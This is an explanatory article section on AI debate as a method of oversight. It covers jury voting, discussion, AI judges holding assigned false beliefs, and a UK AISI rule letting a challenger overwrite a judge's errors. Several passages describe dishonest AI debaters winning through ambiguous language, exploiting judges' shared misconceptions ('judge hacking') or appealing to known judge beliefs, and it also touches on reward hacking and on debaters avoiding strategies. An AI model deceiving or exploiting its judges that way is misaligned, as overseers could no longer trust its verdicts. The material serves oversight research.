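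These figures compare votes before and after a debate, so they don't show how much the voting added. The published percentages imply that 43 of the 216 judges switched to the right answer and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points for individuals. When people are right about half the time, a vote among three of them enlarges any change in their accuracy by about half, which turns 13 points into 19. The panels gained almost exactly that much, so voting seems to have amplified the individual judges' gain from the debate. Weighting votes by confidence added little, getting 47 of the 72 groups right after the debate, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

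In half of the groups, most members held the mistaken broad belief. The weighted vote of these groups was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it, which was no better than the 44.4% that single judges with the mistaken belief had reached.

This is the problem of shared errors again. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time overall. In one case, judges err independently. In the other, each judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions but only 20% of the time on the rest, where most people share a misconception. The table shows how often a majority is right in each case.

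| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 7 | 71% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |

When judges share a misconception, a panel of any size can answer at most two thirds of questions correctly. Adding judges lowers accuracy on the third of questions that most people get wrong. A single judge answers these correctly 20% of the time, a panel of three 10% and a panel of seven 3%.

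Weighting votes by confidence would overcome this limit if people who held the misconception were less sure of their verdicts. In the single-judge debates, they were slightly surer than the others, with an average confidence of 70 against 66. In the panels, they were slightly less sure, at 66 against 69. With differences this small, weighting would change little.

### Letting judges talk to each other

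Discussion, unlike voting, lets a judge who has seen through the falsehood explain it to the others, but it did not improve accuracy in a study by Carro and colleagues. They had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion it was 62.2%, because six people had switched to the right answer and seven had switched away from it.

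The discussion still raised average confidence from 63 to 68 among people with the mistaken broad belief, while their accuracy stayed at 48%. An organiser who treated confidence as a sign of accuracy would wrongly trust their verdicts more after the discussion.

In another version, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two AI systems, one assigned to each answer. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but both changes could be due to chance.

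The experiments with AI panels suggest how discussion can make judges less accurate. The researchers gave some copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, then had them discuss each debate in groups of three. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time. In groups where most members began with the true belief, this lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%.

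In groups of three that did not need a consensus, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often (25.8% of the time) than wrong ones (17.7%). Human judges may behave differently, but requiring a jury to agree gives each member a reason to yield that has nothing to do with the arguments.

### Choosing judges who make different mistakes

If shared errors are the problem, a panel should consist of people who do not share them. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this danger.

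Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 10% of the questions a debater might raise. If they are all wrong about the same questions, the majority is also wrong about 10%, but if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 2.8%. A dishonest debater then has fewer false claims to choose from, but a trained debater will look for those that remain. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore want juries tested against the worst claims debaters can find, not only on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters, who argued for assigned statements, could not provide such a test.

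Their AI panels offer some evidence that diversity helps. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. When the seven judges came from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's side more often when they were wrong than when they were right. However, the mixed judges also played people of different ages and backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mixture of models. The researchers did not test whether diversity also helps when judges vote without discussion.

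It is hard to know in advance which judges will complement each other. *SLMJury* compared all ten possible juries of three drawn from its five best AI judges, and their accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Less similar judges might have done better, but choosing them would require knowing which questions each gets wrong, and therefore knowing the right answers. An organiser could recruit human judges from different political parties, professions or countries, but this should help only with beliefs that divide those groups.

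*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise. A diverse jury may reduce bias, but adding people who cannot follow a proof does not make the jury better at checking it.

### Replacing people with AI judges

An AI judge has no career, family or past decisions to protect. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues seem to favour such judges. They gave GPT-4o a series of personas resembling their human judges in age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. With debate, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But in the earlier experiments on science-fiction stories by Khan and colleagues, people outperformed AI judges under every protocol.

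The difference probably depends on the judge's prior knowledge. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about a story hidden from it, but its training data included a great deal about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as both debater and judge, so the judge may have recognised true claims without help from the debate. That advantage would disappear on the questions debate is meant for, where the judge has less knowledge than the debaters.

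It is also unclear what effect the personas had. If they had made the model judge as their human counterparts would, its verdicts should have matched people's more often. After debates, the model agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. Given how accurate the persona judges and the human judges were, they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. So we can learn little from the persona judges about how biased people respond to a rebuttal, although they may still be useful as judges.

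Carro and colleagues tried to give AI judges beliefs that would interfere with their verdicts. They assigned each judge a broad belief, either true or false, and asked it to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for three of the models.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
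| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

When they held a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth after a debate. This looks like the backfire effect that psychologists have struggled to find in people. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was still wrong four times out of five.

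Claude Sonnet 4 did better with a single consultant than with a debate. When it held a false belief, consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. In a debate, someone always defends the false belief, whereas half the consultants argued only for the truth. Mistaken human judges in the COVID-19 study similarly switched more often when a correct consultant spoke unopposed.

These results may reflect the judges' obedience more than their beliefs. The researchers point out that the judges' instruction to answer from the assigned point of view could conflict with their instruction to change their minds for good reasons. A model that follows the first instruction will look stubborn. A judge that learned a false belief in training, rather than being instructed to hold it, might be easier or harder to correct, and it could not drop the belief by ignoring a prompt.

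Changing the rules can compensate for some weaknesses of AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment in which the researchers weakened the judge so that it relied more on the debate, then let the first debater reply to the second debater's criticism. With this extra turn, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without it. The extra turn helped a judge that lacked ability, but in the odds model a longer debate can make a resistant judge less accurate.

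### Telling debaters what the judge believes

An honest debater who knows what the judge believes can address that belief directly. In the household remedy example, the debater would prove that colds clear up by themselves instead of assuming it.

Telling the debaters about the judge also lets the dishonest one appeal to the judge's existing belief. In the AI debates run by Rahman and colleagues, the judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they did not. The small gap suggests that the knowledge helped the two sides about equally. But the debaters were not trained to exploit a judge, and the judges' personas had little effect on their verdicts, so there may have been little to exploit.

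Telling debaters about the judge does more harm when they can choose what to defend. In the earlier study of moral dilemmas, models often dropped their own position for one that suited the judge. Organisers could prevent this by assigning sides before describing the judge. Assigning sides has drawbacks in training, however, because the finished system will have to choose its own answer, and because someone who doesn't know which answer is true must decide which ones the debaters defend.

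Keeping the judge's beliefs secret is unlikely to work for long. A debater that trains on thousands of verdicts will learn which claims people tend to accept, and a misconception that most people hold is the easiest to learn. Secrecy hides only the beliefs that are unusual to a particular judge. It also leaves the honest debater to guess which step of the argument the judge rejects. For widely shared beliefs, it is better to tell both debaters what the judge believes so that the honest one can respond.

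### Letting the challenger correct the judge

All these remedies are meant to make the judge's answers more accurate. Another approach is to accept that some answers will be wrong and change what a debater needs to do to win.

Debaters can mislead even an unbiased judge. UK AISI describes earlier debates between people at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. One response was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved from an earlier point in the debate. This exposes a debater who uses a word in one sense and later claims to have meant another, because the saved copy's answer can't depend on which meaning became convenient later. Cross-examination is hard to test on people because nobody can save and restore a person's state of mind.

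Researchers at the British institute have proposed a related rule for mistakes by the judge. Alice claims that a statement is true, and Bob challenges it. The debate breaks the claim down into small questions for the judge. Once Bob knows the statement, he decides which questions he would mark as ones that the judge gets wrong. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with one of his own. He may mark only a small share of questions, ε. If *R*(*x*) = 1 means that Bob has marked question *x*, and μ describes how likely each question is to come up, then the rule requires

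Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question *x* drawn from μ.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has a case that holds no matter which set of answers of that size Bob overwrites.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can overwrite 20 answers. Alice's case consists of chains of questions. Each chain alone establishes her statement if the judge gives the answers she needs, but one contrary answer breaks it. If no two chains share a question, each answer Bob overwrites breaks at most one chain. He can break at most 20 chains, so Alice needs 21.

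Several things follow from this example:

- If all the chains rest on a common premise, Bob can break them all by overwriting one answer, so Alice gains nothing by repeating one argument in 21 forms.
- Long chains may not fit. If each needs 50 questions, the 1,000 questions contain only 20 separate chains, and Alice loses even when her statement is true. With chains of ten questions, she could have as many as 100.
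- The judge may also make mistakes that hurt Alice. If the judge wrongly rejects a step in 20 of her chains and Bob overwrites an answer in 20 others, she needs 41.

The rule therefore works like a demanding standard of proof. It stops Alice from winning with a false statement that depends on a few of the judge's errors, but it also makes the judge reject many true statements for which she has only one or two good arguments.

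When a judge resists an unwelcome truth, the result depends on which debater defends it. Suppose Alice claims that the household remedy works, and the judge wrongly believes that colds do not clear up without treatment. Bob can mark the question of whether they do and overwrite the judge's answer, so Alice's case fails even though the judge never changes his mind. If Alice instead claims that the remedy is useless, her argument fails because of the same false belief, and the rule does not let her overwrite the judge's answer. An organiser who ran both debates would find neither claim established. This is better than a verdict for the falsehood, but the organiser still would not learn that the remedy is useless.

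### Which questions the allowance should cover

The rule's 2% allowance is a percentage of μ, so it means little until μ is defined. The researchers describe two candidates for μ but have not settled on either.

One option is the range of questions that people ordinarily answer. Organisers could estimate how often judges get these wrong by giving a sample to teams of experts with plenty of time. But a debate about an obscure point in medicine uses hardly any of these questions. If there are a million of them, Bob can mark 20,000. He could therefore mark all of the few hundred that matter to the debate, and Alice would lose whether or not her statement was true.

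The other candidate is the set of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Bob's allowance would then be in proportion to what is at issue, and the organisers could collect the questions from the debates. But nobody knows whether judges are right about 98% of these questions, especially as training steers debates towards the ones judges get wrong. An error rate measured at the start of training will be out of date by the end. If judges are wrong about 10% of the questions by then, a 2% allowance leaves most of their errors in place.

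Motivated judges make this worse because their errors cluster on particular topics. Someone who cannot accept that a vaccine is safe may answer nearly every question about vaccine trials wrongly and be reliable about everything else. This person would make few mistakes on everyday questions, but too many in a debate about the vaccine for a small error allowance to cover.

Nobody can directly check that a given ε is large enough, because many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful verdicts and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest workable ε, but it may still be too small for safety.

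Bob also has to mark his questions in a form that someone can check, but he cannot list every question that might arise. The proposed solution borrows from cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of Bob before the debate. For each question they want to check, they restart the copy from that saved state and ask whether it would reject the judge's answer. They can do this for a random sample of questions. If the copy rejects 60 answers out of 500, or 12%, Bob has far exceeded an allowance of 2%. However, the copy must have worked out in advance where the judge is likely to be wrong, which may be too much to expect on a difficult subject.

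The rule helps only if Bob looks for the judge's mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes a similar key assumption, that debaters do not avoid exploring some of the strategies open to them. The sketch concerns an AI system that does safety research inside a company. According to the sketch, a few mistakes would be acceptable in that setting, and further training could correct them. A judge who sometimes clings to a falsehood therefore does limited damage there, provided that the errors stay few as the debaters learn where to find them.
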